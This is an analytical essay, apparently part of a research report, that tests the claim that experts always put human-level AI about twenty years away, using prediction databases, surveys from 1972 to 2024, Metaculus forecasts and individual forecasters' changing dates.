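The medians are also hard to compare because they are calendar years. If AGI researchers made their predictions earlier than other AI researchers, they would name earlier years even if both groups expected the same wait. AI Impacts had not checked for this. The effect can be large. In its figures from before 2000, the median was 1988 for AI researchers and 2031 for futurists, at least partly because most of the AI researchers had written much earlier. Armstrong's shares are better in this respect because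 they measure the wait from the year of each prediction, and they also show AGI researchers as more optimistic.

Kruel's interviews show a larger gap, but they are not independent confirmation because they cover many of the same people. By contrast, according to AI Impacts, the Future of Humanity Institute's 2011 survey suggests that people in computer science and other parts of academia held fairly similar views, though AI Impacts had not examined the survey closely.

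The "others" are the hardest group to interpret. They made six predictions since 2000, so their median is the midpoint of the third and fourth dates, which may be far apart. If the third were 2062 and the fourth 2140, the median would be 2101. That might explain why AI Impacts gives 2101 in one table and 2062 in another, but confirming it would require the individual dates.

### Who counts as an expert

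Even with correct labels, whether experts differ from non-experts depends on whether futurists count as experts. If only the two kinds of AI researcher count, then 13 of 35 experts, or 37 per cent, put AI ten to twenty-five years away, compared with 8 of 23 non-experts, or 35 per cent. This looks similar to the 2012 result. If futurists count too, the figures become 20 of 50, or 40 per cent, and 1 of 8, or 13 per cent (own arithmetic from the inferred counts).

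In the first comparison, two differences cancel out. Futurists are about as optimistic as AGI researchers, while the remaining non-experts are more pessimistic than either group of researchers. The two totals alone could suggest that expertise has no effect on the dates people predict, even though some groups within them appear to disagree by decades.

The twenty-year saying also fits some groups better than others. About half of the predictions by AGI researchers and futurists put AI ten to twenty-five years away, compared with 27 per cent of those by AI researchers outside AGI. A smooth curve with a median wait of thirty years would put 29 per cent in that range, so the predictions by AI researchers outside AGI show no sign of a cluster. Armstrong saw a clear tendency towards those years in every group except "others", but only six of the 22 predictions by AI researchers outside AGI fall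 in the range, which hardly supports the claim for that group.

AGI researchers make up more than a third of the researchers in this comparison, probably far more than their share of the field. If they made up a tenth, and each group's predictions were distributed as they are now, the proportion of researchers' predictions falling between ten and twenty-five years ahead would drop from 37 to 30 per cent (own arithmetic). Some of the clustering in the pooled predictions may therefore be due to which researchers were included.

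Newer surveys avoid the labelling problem by recruiting each group separately and asking everyone the same question at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel of experts and superforecasters expected AGI to arrive. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Even if they gave the same dates as the experts, knowledge of AI could still be useful for forecasting, because the superforecasters may have read what the experts think and adjusted their own dates to match.

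### Knowledge or self-selection

AGI researchers might expect AI sooner because they know more about how to build it. Grace suggests in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014) that AGI research may be very promising and that people close to it are in the best position to notice. Alternatively, they may have chosen this work because they already expected AI soon, before they knew anything special about it.

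AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes the second possibility with a simple model in which a person's view depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or an understanding of the history of technology. People who are already optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and the most optimistic among them are more likely to work on AGI. As a result, experts expect AI sooner than a random group of people with the same knowledge would.

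In a hypothetical field, a hundred researchers know the same things and on average expect AI in 2050. The ten most optimistic, whose average is 2032, leave to work on AGI. The remaining ninety now average 2052, so the two groups differ by twenty years even though nobody has changed their mind. The AGI researchers' average is eighteen years earlier than the original average, while the others' is only two years later, which is why AI Impacts expects most of the bias to be in the smaller, selected group.

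AI Impacts estimates that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups, about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. The bias could be larger than the gap if learning about AGI makes researchers predict later dates, because that would hide part of their original optimism. AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise could move the dates in either direction.

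Either selection or knowledge could also explain the shape of the gap. Grace observed that the AGI researchers' predictions resemble the most optimistic half of the other AI researchers' predictions, as one would expect if optimists had moved into AGI. But if AGI researchers had instead learned something that halved the wait they expect, those who would have said 10, 40 and 120 years would now say 5, 20 and 60. The gap would then grow from five years among the optimists to sixty among the pessimists, which matches the range AI Impacts found about as well as selection does.

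A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking students, before they choose a specialism, when they expect human-level AI, and asking them again some years later. If selection is responsible, the future AGI researchers should already give earlier dates than the other students in the first round. If knowledge is responsible, their dates should move earlier after they start working on AGI. The 2012 database cannot be used for this test because it rarely contains forecasts that people made before entering the field.

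A single large survey cannot provide this test either. In 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues collected forecasts from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is some evidence against bias from who chose to answer, but it doesn't rule out bias from who chose to work on AI.

### When expert judgement works

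Armstrong and Sotala also drew on research into why some experts judge well and others badly, which gave them a reason to distrust expert timelines that does not depend on the misread column. In *Competence in experts*, the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) argued that competence depends heavily on the task, and attributed earlier studies' disagreement about expert ability to the fields they had examined. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had concentrated on experts in subjects such as physics.

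Armstrong and Sotala reproduce his list of favourable conditions. Experts tend to do well when the material stays the same, the problem repeats, objective analysis is possible, and they can divide the problem into parts. They tend to do badly on unique problems that change as they work. Feedback is particularly important, because experts can improve only if they find out when they were wrong.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for research on errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, known for studying experienced people making decisions at work, had disagreed about intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler explain in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the two conditions are connected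 because experience gives accurate feedback only when the task is predictable.

A weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check 365 forecasts a year. Someone who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would arrive by 1985 had to wait twenty years to check one, and could learn little from the result about which assumption had been wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found that only one of Shanteau's conditions for good expert performance clearly applied to AI timelines, which was that people expect and tolerate some errors.

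The 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, suggests that feedback on related work may not be enough for reliable forecasting. Its organisers, who included the computer scientist John McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon, proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as making machines use language and form abstract concepts. Armstrong and colleagues judged this the most reliable-looking forecast available at the time, because the organisers had experience of computing and had divided the problem sensibly. But their experience was with problems that turned out to be much easier. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly argued in 1965 that the optimism would fade and that machines would have difficulty with the ambiguity of human language.

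This is a striking example of an outsider doing better than experts, but it is only one, and Armstrong and colleagues chose it because the predictions were famous. Outsiders also made many bad predictions that nobody remembers. The example did not involve a date for human-level AI, so it cannot show whether researchers or outsiders are better at predicting that date.

Grace points out in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* that Shanteau's list does not show how much harder AI timelines are to predict than other things, or how accurate anyone will be under a given combination of conditions. It also does not predict the direction of the errors. Forecasters without feedback could expect AI too early or too late, or scatter their dates over several centuries. The list gives a reason to doubt a forecast of twenty years, but it does not explain why forecasters would choose twenty rather than fifty.

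Lack of feedback affects both experts and non-experts, but Armstrong and Sotala say there is even less reason to trust a non-expert's unsupported judgement. A participant in the reading group compared AI researchers to bakers, whose skill with cakes would not make them good at predicting the future of the cake industry. Others replied that AI researchers have important information that outsiders lack, and that a general forecaster would be at a serious disadvantage without it. Both points can be true, since knowing how current systems work is different from knowing how long the remaining problems will take to solve.

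Researchers can improve the conditions for forecasting somewhat by dividing the problem into parts, stating their assumptions in an explicit model, and predicting intermediate steps. Someone who predicted each year which tasks machines could do twelve months later would get regular feedback. Comparing those forecasts with the forecasts of informed outsiders would test expertise more directly than comparing two histograms of predicted dates, most of which are still in the future. People who forecast well one year ahead might still not forecast well twenty years ahead, especially if human-level AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

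## Comparing failed and early predictions with later ones

By 2012, fifteen of the 95 predictions in the database had failed, because the predicted year had passed without human-level AI. Most were made before the "AI winter", the slump in funding and confidence of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years away these fifteen predictions had placed human-level AI, and the chart bore an "uncanny similarity" to their charts of expert and non-expert predictions. They inferred that recent predictions may well suffer from the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

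If this argument were sound, the twenty-year saying would be more damaging, because forecasters would be repeating a mistake as well as a number. The misread expertise column does not undermine the argument, since the two charts together cover all 95 predictions however they are labelled. But the charts also include the fifteen failed predictions, so some similarity was guaranteed. More seriously, failed predictions are not a fair sample of past predictions.

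### Why failed predictions look short

Until human-level AI exists, every prediction fails once its date passes, however carefully the forecaster chose the date. A prediction made in 2000 could therefore have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than twelve years away. The collection starts in 1950, so no prediction of more than 62 years could have failed by 2012, including the twelve that put AI more than 75 years away.

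AI Impacts used an invented scenario to show how this comparison misleads. In it, three people make a prediction in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, one says human-level AI is ten years away, one says twenty and one says thirty. The table gives the predicted year in each case.

| Year of prediction | "10 years" | "20 years" | "30 years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
| 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
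| 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |

If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, six predictions have failed: three for ten years ahead, two for twenty and one for thirty. Their average wait is about seventeen years, compared with twenty for all nine predictions, even though people made the same predictions every time.

Suppose nine more people make predictions in 2010. For all eighteen predictions to have the same 3:2:1 split as the failures, nine must be for ten years, six for twenty and three for thirty. The earlier forecasters made three of each, so the nine new predictions must split 6, 3 and 0, with an average wait of about thirteen years. If the new predictions had split 3, 3 and 3 like the old ones, the full set would not match the failures. A match between the two histograms is therefore evidence that what people predict has changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

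The size of the bias depends on how long ago people made their predictions. If the rounds of predictions had been a hundred years apart, the dates given in all the earlier predictions would have passed, and the failures would represent those predictions fairly. AI Impacts notes that the predictions actually collected typically put human-level AI about twenty years away, and that the rounds are typically about twenty years apart, so the bias matters.

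Looking only at failed predictions can make a cluster around twenty years seem stronger than it was. As a rough illustration, suppose the waits predicted in 1965 followed a log-normal distribution with a median of 25 years and a log standard deviation of 1. By 2012, only predictions of 47 years or less would have failed. Their median wait would be about 18 years, and 27 per cent of them would fall between fifteen and twenty-five years, compared with 20 per cent of all the 1965 predictions (own arithmetic).

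This does not prove that recent predictions give shorter timelines than earlier ones. A histogram of only fifteen predictions is very rough, and it could resemble the histogram of the full set by luck, whether or not people's habits had changed.

Forecasters who predicted similar waits did not necessarily make similar mistakes. Some AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Forecasters of the 1970s and 1980s, such as Moravec, extrapolated the growth of computing power until it matched their estimates for the brain. Either method could lead to a prediction of twenty years, but the first could fail because chess turned out to be a narrow skill, and the second because hardware alone was not enough.

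### Predictions before and after 2000

A fairer comparison sorts predictions by when people made them, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this with its edited collection, using minPY dates. It found a correlation of 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the predicted time to AI, so later forecasters tended to put AI very slightly further away.

The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gives until human-level AI would be about zero if predictors always gave the same number of years, and negative if they kept to a fixed calendar date. With about sixty predictions, a correlation of 0.13 is compatible with true values from about −0.13 to 0.37 (own calculation), so it shows no clear trend.

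The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years to the predicted date is weaker evidence for constant distance than it seems, because a few very late dates can hide a trend, as they can in the correlation with age. Suppose the years people name are unrelated to when they write, and the years of writing have a standard deviation of fifteen years, which is a guess. If the named years have a standard deviation of 26 years, the figure Armstrong and colleagues gave for dates up to 2100, the correlation should be about −0.5. If a few predictions for around the year 3000 raise that standard deviation to 150 years, the correlation should be only about −0.1, which the data do not exclude (own arithmetic). A rank correlation would be a better test.

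AI Impacts also split the collection at 2000. It says it chose that year as a natural cutoff for recent predictions, knowing only that there were plenty of later ones. For each group, it plotted the share of people who expected AI within any given number of years. The two curves never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, which AI Impacts considered fairly likely to happen by chance.

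The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two samples, uses exactly this largest gap between the curves. With 18 early predictions and 41 late ones, the gap is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if it exceeds about

1.36 × √((18 + 41) / (18 × 41)) = 0.38,

or 38 percentage points. Two samples of this size from the same population would differ by 15 points or more over nine times in ten (own arithmetic), so AI Impacts was right that chance could explain the gap.

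But the test could also miss a large change. If waits follow a log-normal curve with a log standard deviation of 1, and the median wait doubled from fifteen to thirty years, the true curves would be at most 27 points apart. The median would have to grow to about 2.7 times its original length for the true gap to reach 38 points (own arithmetic). The comparison is therefore consistent with the two groups having the same habits, but doesn't establish it.

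The two groups also contain different mixes of people. The early group has seven AI researchers, eight futurists, three others and no AGI researchers. The late group has thirteen AGI researchers and only six futurists. Futurists and AGI researchers both tend to expect AI soon, and together they make up almost the same share of each group, 44 per cent of the early one and 46 per cent of the late one (own arithmetic). The curves may be similar partly because AGI researchers took the place of futurists.

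The predicted dates show much the same pattern as the waits. The median minPY was 2024 for predictions made before 2000 and 2042 for those made since, a difference of eighteen years. The later predictions were made perhaps fifteen to twenty-five years after the earlier ones, depending on the averaging method (own estimate), so the predicted date moved back about as fast as time passed. AI Impacts warns that the early median is noisy.

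AI Impacts regards similar predictions over the decades as some evidence that forecasters were not responding to events. It adds that this evidence is weaker than it may seem, because some reasonable forecasts, such as one that depends on a single insight, also keep putting the event the same number of years away.

### The six predictions from before 1980

The oldest predictions in the edited collection do look different. All six from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, below the whole collection's median of thirty. If each prediction had an even chance of being below the median, the probability of all six being below it would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

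This figure probably overstates the evidence. AI Impacts explained its choice of 2000 but gave no reason for 1980, so it may have chosen that cutoff after noticing that the earliest predictions were short. If six long predictions would have seemed equally noteworthy, the chance of a result this striking doubles to 1 in 32. The chance rises further if AI Impacts would also have reported a similar pattern using a cutoff of 1975 or 1985.

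The calculation is also valid only if the six forecasters reached their dates independently. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime" and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. If the six predictions are only as informative as three independent ones, the chance rises to 1 in 8 (own arithmetic).

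The result may even depend on which statement AI Impacts kept when it removed repeated predictions by the same person. Good, for example, made at least four in eleven years. In 1959 he guessed twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly thirteen to thirty years. In 1962 he predicted 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994.

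Three of these statements put AI less than thirty years away, but the 1965 one sets a deadline of thirty-five years. If one of the six entries is Good's, using his 1965 statement instead would leave only five of the six below the median. The chance of at least five falling below it is 7 in 64, or 11 per cent (own arithmetic), which few people would find striking.

There is still some reason to think that the earliest published predictions were unusually optimistic. Six predictions that had all come due and failed by 2010 are a small sample, but AI Impacts selected them by date rather than outcome, so they are a fairer sample than Armstrong and Sotala's fifteen. They are weaker evidence about researchers who published no date, including those who thought AI impossible.

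### Michie's survey of 1972

In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Michie, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, published results from a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. He warned that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the field's progress and that the poll only sampled "subjective opinion". His article says little about the method, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

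A paper from the same year, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, appears to give the same results as a table. Muehlhauser reports the percentages:

| Expected wait for human-level AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% |
| More than 50 years | 42% |

*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace 2015) reports that the survey's 63 respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, with none between twenty and fifty years. The median answer was fifty years, but people who expected thirty-five may have chosen fifty as the next option up. If the real expectations of those who chose fifty were spread between twenty and fifty years, the median was about forty (own arithmetic), which is at the upper end of the usual range for surveys since 2005.

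Either figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI researchers have always said twenty years. Either is also evidence that the six early predictions did not represent the field in 1972. Even if everyone in the middle group privately expected AI within thirty years, only 59 per cent of respondents would have expected it that soon, and the chance that six people picked at random would all expect it by then would be about 4 per cent (own arithmetic).

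Public predictions probably give earlier dates than survey answers, but this may not explain the whole difference. If the gap is a decade, a public prediction of less than thirty years corresponds to a survey answer of less than forty. About half of the respondents expected AI that soon, which brings the chance that six people would all do so back to 1 in 64 (own arithmetic). A change of opinion is the other likely explanation, since at least five of the six predictions are older than the survey. Grace thinks researchers may have been extremely optimistic very early on but soon moved to something like contemporary views.

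The survey apparently did not include a question about how confident people were, and its published results don't show how the organisers chose the respondents. But it has 63 answers, compared with the six short predictions, and Grace points out that this is more than all the predictions in the original database up to 2005. The original database counted the whole survey as one prediction, although Grace found that it seemed to appear a second time by accident, through the paper by Firschein and colleagues. The edited collection leaves surveys out, so its readers see only those six predictions.

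The respondents were cautious but not accurate. Grace observed in 2015 that almost three quarters of their answers had not yet failed. The fifty-year answers expired in 2022, and unless human-level AI existed by then, almost three fifths of all the answers have now failed (own arithmetic). The survey is good evidence that the typical answer was not always twenty years, but it does not show that researchers in 1972 could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

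### How common short predictions were in each period

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources to read them in context. He acknowledges that his method was not systematic, and he presents his conclusions as impressions. They are useful because they do not depend on the small number of dates in the collection.

He agrees that early optimism was real. He puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and thinks some of the first researchers expected human-level AI to take only a couple of decades. Some overestimated what chess would teach them and thought they could work out how people think within a few years.

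But Muehlhauser found that people commonly exaggerate how optimistic the best-known predictions were. Simon's remark that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, which Muehlhauser dates to 1960, comes from a passage about the division of labour. Simon went on to say that people would keep their greatest advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unstructured problem solving, and services that need face-to-face contact, so it is unclear whether he was predicting human-level AI.

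Another famous prediction may have been made up. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained of imaginary quotations. Darrach's article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the moon. The original database includes a prediction by Darrach. If it is also one of the six in the edited version, removing it leaves five short predictions out of five. The chance of that is 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 64 for six out of six (own arithmetic).

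Muehlhauser also found signs of caution that a list of predicted dates would miss. In 1960 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an estimate that machines would need about twenty years to do much militarily significant thinking alone, then remarked that the last fifteen of those years might be "10 or 500". Shannon, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early AI publications didn't discuss how soon human-level AI would arrive. People coding predictions as dates can use little of this evidence, so the collection makes the early field look more uniformly optimistic than it was.

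After about 1973, predictions match the saying even less well. Muehlhauser found that few experts then discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier promises. AI became fashionable again in the early 1980s, but the excitement was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions on a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel where senior researchers warned their colleagues against overclaiming.

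The edited collection gives the same account. The table combines Muehlhauser's counts with those of AI Impacts, and the figure for 1993 to 1999 was calculated for this report by subtraction.

| Period | Dated predictions | Who made them |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1971 | 5 | Early AI scientists |
| 1971–1992 | 3 | Moravec (two) and the AI scientist David Waltz |
| 1993–1999 | About 10 | Probably mostly futurists |
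| 2000 onwards | 41 | Mixed, but more than half come from Kruel's interviews |

Three predictions in 22 years are too few to show that AI was "always" twenty years away, whatever the predicted dates were. The number may be low partly because the search was incomplete. Muehlhauser came across several suitable forecasts that the collectors had missed, and he suspects that people with contacts in machine learning instead of futurism would have found a different set. But the histories he read also describe researchers in the field as having become wary of such predictions, so a better search might not find many more twenty-year forecasts.

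The comparison with a 2000 cutoff also covers little history. More than half of the "early" predictions come from the seven years just before the cutoff, so the test mainly compares the late 1990s with the following decade or so.

Muehlhauser says his collection has 65 predictions, but his categories add up to 75: 5 by early AI scientists, 18 by the futurists of the 1990s, 23 from Kruel's interviews and 29 others. The last figure should probably be 19, which gives the right total and fits his statement that the first three groups make up about 70 per cent.

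Even where the typical waits of these groups are similar, the collection does not follow one community that kept repeating the same forecast.

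## Following the time to AI across repeated forecasts

Muehlhauser examined a chart by Grace that combined individual predictions with survey results, and it looked to him as if the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. But he was judging by eye, and the early and late forecasts came from different people. He suggested that a better method would be to ask the most-cited AI scientists roughly the same questions every three to five years.

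Repeating a survey question helps because many errors cancel out when the rounds are compared. Suppose the wording makes everyone answer ten years too late. If the true medians are 2050 in one round and 2045 in the next, the survey will report 2060 and 2055, which still gives the correct change of five years. Nobody has to interpret a phrase such as "within thirty years" either, and the results include people who expect AI in 2150 and would never have published a date.

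The rate at which the predicted date moves is

r = (later predicted year − earlier predicted year) / (years between the two forecasts).

If the time to AI stays constant, the predicted date moves one year later each year, and r is 1. If forecasters keep to a fixed date, r is 0. A negative r means the predicted date is moving earlier, so the time to AI shrinks by more than a year each year. An r above 1 means the time to AI is growing.

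Errors cancel between repeated forecasts only if the question and the kind of people answering it stay the same. A survey that recruits new people each time can give a different median because the sample changed. A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, mostly avoids this problem, although some members drop out.

### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the latest survey, from December 2024. In all four, AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than cognitive abilities comparable to a human's.

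The second column below gives the year by which the researchers collectively saw a 50 per cent chance of such a machine. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

| Survey | Median year | Time to AI | Year if the wait had stayed at 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 years | 2067 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years | 2068 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years | 2069 |

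The predicted wait got shorter. Researchers predicted almost the same date in 2022 as in 2016, so the wait fell by seven years over those six years. The date then moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, and another five years earlier in the next fourteen. Over the whole period, r is about −2.4.

Sources differ slightly on the 2022 median. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article about the newest round on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives 2059. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, gives 2060, which fits the thirteen-year shift reported with the 2023 results.

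*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts calculate these medians by fitting a curve to the years and probabilities that each respondent gives, then combining the curves. Both steps require judgement, and the result can differ from the middle respondent's date. Suppose three people give AI an 80, a 50 and a 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. The middle person's median is 2040, but the average chance by then is only 45 per cent, so a curve that averages the three reaches 50 per cent later. Another method could therefore change every date in the table, but if analysts used it for every round, it would be unlikely to eliminate a 27-year fall in the wait.

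Changes in the sample are a more serious concern. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 and 2023 surveys asked mostly identical questions, but the number of respondents rose from about 700 at two venues to 2,778 at six. If researchers at the four added venues expected AI sooner, they would account for part of the thirteen-year shift. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check this by recalculating the 2023 median for the original two venues.

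The 2024 round also used six venues, so the comparison with 2023 is cleaner. If the predicted wait had stayed the same, the median would have moved from 2047 to about 2048, but it moved to 2042 instead. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 per cent. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. If those researchers expect AI sooner than others do and make up a shrinking share of the sample, the real shift towards earlier dates was larger than the surveys show.

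### The later dates for full automation

Other participants in the same surveys forecast when full automation of labour would arrive. AI Impacts defines this as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2164 in the 2022 survey, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

These dates are hard to reconcile with the others. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should also be able to do every job, so full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet in 2024 the researchers predicted that it would come 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers do not know why the gap is so large, although differences in definition and wording probably contribute.

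RAND explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have understood it that way, but the definition requires only that people could build the machines, not that anyone deploy them.

The choice of question therefore matters more here than any change between the surveys. In 2024, researchers in the same field put AI 18 years away under one description and 74 under another. Someone could quote the first figure to show that researchers always say "about twenty years", but the second has never been close to twenty. Both forecasts did get shorter. The wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 74 in little more than two years, and the gap between the two medians narrowed from 104 years to 56 (own arithmetic).

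### Forecasting platforms and panels

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time, shows changes of opinion more quickly than a survey. According to RAND, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The predicted wait fell from about fifty years to about seven, so it must have passed through the band of sixteen to twenty-five years, but it did not stay there.

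More recently, the site's forecasts have stopped moving earlier. In August 2025, the median for its question on the "first general AI system" was July 2032. By July 2026, it was October 2032, only three months later. Over the same eleven months, the median for "weakly general AI", an easier target, moved from April 2027 to August 2028.

| Series | Period | Predicted date | Wait | r (own arithmetic) |
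|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2016 to 2024 | 2061 → 2042 | 45 → 18 years | −2.4 |
| AI Impacts, full automation | 2022 to 2024 | 2164 → 2098 | 142 → 74 years | −28 |
| Metaculus, AGI | 2020 to early 2026 | 2070 → 2033 | 50 → 7 years | −6 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | August 2025 to July 2026 | July 2032 → October 2032 | 83 → 75 months | 0.3 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2025 to July 2026 | April 2027 → August 2028 | 20 → 25 months | 1.5 |

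Only the median forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later at least as fast as time passed, and it started about two years away. If that continued, forecasts would keep placing weakly general AI at least two years away. Eleven months is too short to establish a pattern, however, and these medians may also reverse direction. If RAND's early 2026 figure of about 2033 belongs to the same question as the earlier figures for the "first general AI system", that median moved later and then earlier again within a year.

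Metaculus has weaknesses too. Its forecasters in 2026 are not the same group as in 2020. Its questions also need precise criteria so that the site can settle them. RAND notes that narrower criteria are easier to meet, which probably makes these dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A good record on short-term questions also does not guarantee an accurate forecast on this one.

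The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters every month. In the round of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert expected it by 2050, which is 24 years away and just inside the band. If one person held both median views, they would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 per cent, or 40 per cent. Their year of even odds would therefore be later than 2050, and could easily be more than twenty-five years away (own arithmetic).

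The panel's date also doesn't belong in AI Impacts' series, because the two groups consist of different people who answered different questions. Adding it would make the median seem to have moved from 2042 to 2050 in less than eighteen months. The panel's answers will be most useful when compared with its own later ones.

### People who keep a date and people who move it

The median forecast can stay the same number of years away even when no individual's forecast does. This can happen, for example, if people who predict early dates stop publishing forecasts and people who predict later dates start. Tracking named forecasters over time avoids this problem.

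Of the forecasters in the 2012 collection, I. J. Good comes closest to fitting the saying. Between 1959 and 1970, his central guess for when human-level AI would arrive moved fifteen years later, and the wait he predicted grew from twenty years to twenty-four, though his other statements in those years gave different waits.

Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his date of 2029. It was 27 years away when he made his bet with Kapor in 2002, and only three years away by 2026. A forecaster who wanted to avoid being proved wrong would have moved the date long ago. Because Kurzweil kept it, his forecast will soon succeed or fail. Keeping the date does not make the forecast right, since a person can hold on to a date out of stubbornness as well as out of confidence in a trend.

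Recent forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. By the end of 2025 it had moved later, to 2035. Between July 2022 and January 2024, the time remaining until his median date fell from 28 years to 14, so it crossed the whole band in at most eighteen months. A survey in early 2023 might have counted him among the experts who said "twenty years".

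Kokotajlo kept a median of 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. Over the next year he moved it more than three years later, to the end of 2030. In November 2026 he wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this among several newly alarmed statements. An intelligence explosion is a rapid improvement in AI driven by AI systems that do AI research. The remark is therefore not a new median for human-level AI, but it suggests a much shorter wait than he had given in January.

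These changes look more like reactions to news than a habit of placing human-level AI a comfortable number of years away. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, saying that progress was somewhat slower than in his group's scenario. Mother Jones describes a report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, as the most influential new evidence behind the alarm of November 2026. METR concluded that AI development at the company Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. The forecasts did not stay the same number of years away, though outsiders cannot judge whether the forecasters reacted by the right amount because Anthropic withheld the most important data.

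### RAND's two-decade window

Despite the survey results, people still claim that experts always say twenty years. In an appendix, RAND repeats the claim of a 15-to-25-year bias and says the bias appears "regardless of when asked". RAND also notes that the 2023 median of 2047 is still within the two-decade window, and leaves open whether progress has broken the pattern or only shifted it.

RAND attributes the bias to early expert surveys, but the evidence for it comes from the published predictions in the 2012 database. RAND is more careful in its methods chapter, where it calls the pattern "moving horizon" bias and warns that the finding rests on a limited dataset. The appendix does not include that warning.

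RAND is right that the 2023 survey's median of 2047 was in the window, at 24 years away. But RAND also reports medians of 2061 for the 2016 survey and 2060 for the 2022 survey, which were 45 and 38 years away, well outside the window. A bias that appears in every survey should have appeared in those two as well, so the 2023 result cannot be a continuation of an earlier pattern.

Any forecast that starts far away and comes closer has to pass through the range of sixteen to twenty-five years away. If the predicted date stays fixed, as Kurzweil's did, the forecast stays in this range for ten calendar years. If the date moves earlier at the rate AI Impacts' surveys found, the forecast passes through the range in about three years (own arithmetic). A single forecast in this range is therefore weak evidence that AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away, because the predicted date could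 be moving later each year, staying fixed or moving earlier.

The 2024 median of 2042 was also in the window, so two of the four rounds support RAND's observation taken on its own. The test is whether later rounds stay there. In a survey at the end of 2034, a median still in the window would fall between 2050 and 2059, whereas a fixed date would still be 2042. A survey in 2026 would hardly distinguish the two, because a constant wait of eighteen years would put the median at 2044, only two years after the fixed date.

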